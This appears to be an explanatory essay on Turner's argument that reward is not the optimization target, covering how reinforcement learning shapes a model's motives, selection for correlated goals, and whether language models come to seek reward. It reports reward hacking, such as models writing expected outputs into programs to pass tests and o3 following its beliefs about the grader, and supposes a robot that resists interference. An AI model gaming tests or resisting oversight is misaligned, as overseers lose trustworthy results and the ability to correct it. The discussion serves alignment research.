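The argument begins with the training update, which makes the computations that led to a reward more likely to run again. If a robot gets reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever made it notice the trash and pick it up. Training strengthens thoughts about reward only if the robot was having them and they contributed to the action. Mallen and Shlegeris summarize this view by saying that reward "chisels" patterns of thought into the network.

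Turner also points out that selecting for reward selects for everything that goes with it. If the robot earns reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things. Evolution is his main example of the gap between what a process selects for and what the selected agents want. It selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people treat that as their purpose in life.

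Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't settle what heavy training selects, because they assume that the learner tries everything. A person who never tries cocaine doesn't become addicted to it, however rewarding it would have been. Motives, like behaviors, have to appear before reward can act on them.

Even if Turner is right, a robot devoted to collecting trash may still pursue outcomes and resist anyone who interferes. His argument therefore rules out only one source of danger.

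*Two notions of a goal* responds by distinguishing the states an agent tries to bring about from the measure of success by which it learns. The two are separate in a model that stops learning before release, because the finished model only chooses actions. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, acts and learns at the same time. If a deployed model did this, reward would keep reshaping its aims, and Turner's distinction would be less reassuring.

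Turner originally assumed that a system would form its main values before it had any idea of reward. But a language model's pretraining data includes text about reward, graders and reward hacking, so thoughts about them can appear early in reinforcement learning, and training can reinforce them. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

He doesn't think ordinary reward hacking refutes his view. A model that writes the expected outputs into its program has found an unintended way to pass the tests, and it could care about the tests, the task or the user's approval. Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3's behavior increasingly followed its beliefs about the grader is harder to explain this way, as is Anthropic's Opus 4.8 experiment. Even in those cases, the model might have learned to consult "what the grader wants" in certain settings,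 with no single aim behind it.

Turner has described a result that would prove his forecast wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instructions to maximize reward and no demonstrations of doing so, would have to produce a model that tries to influence the reward signal itself. Given a clear choice between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward, the model would also have to choose the reward more than 70% of the time across many kinds of task.
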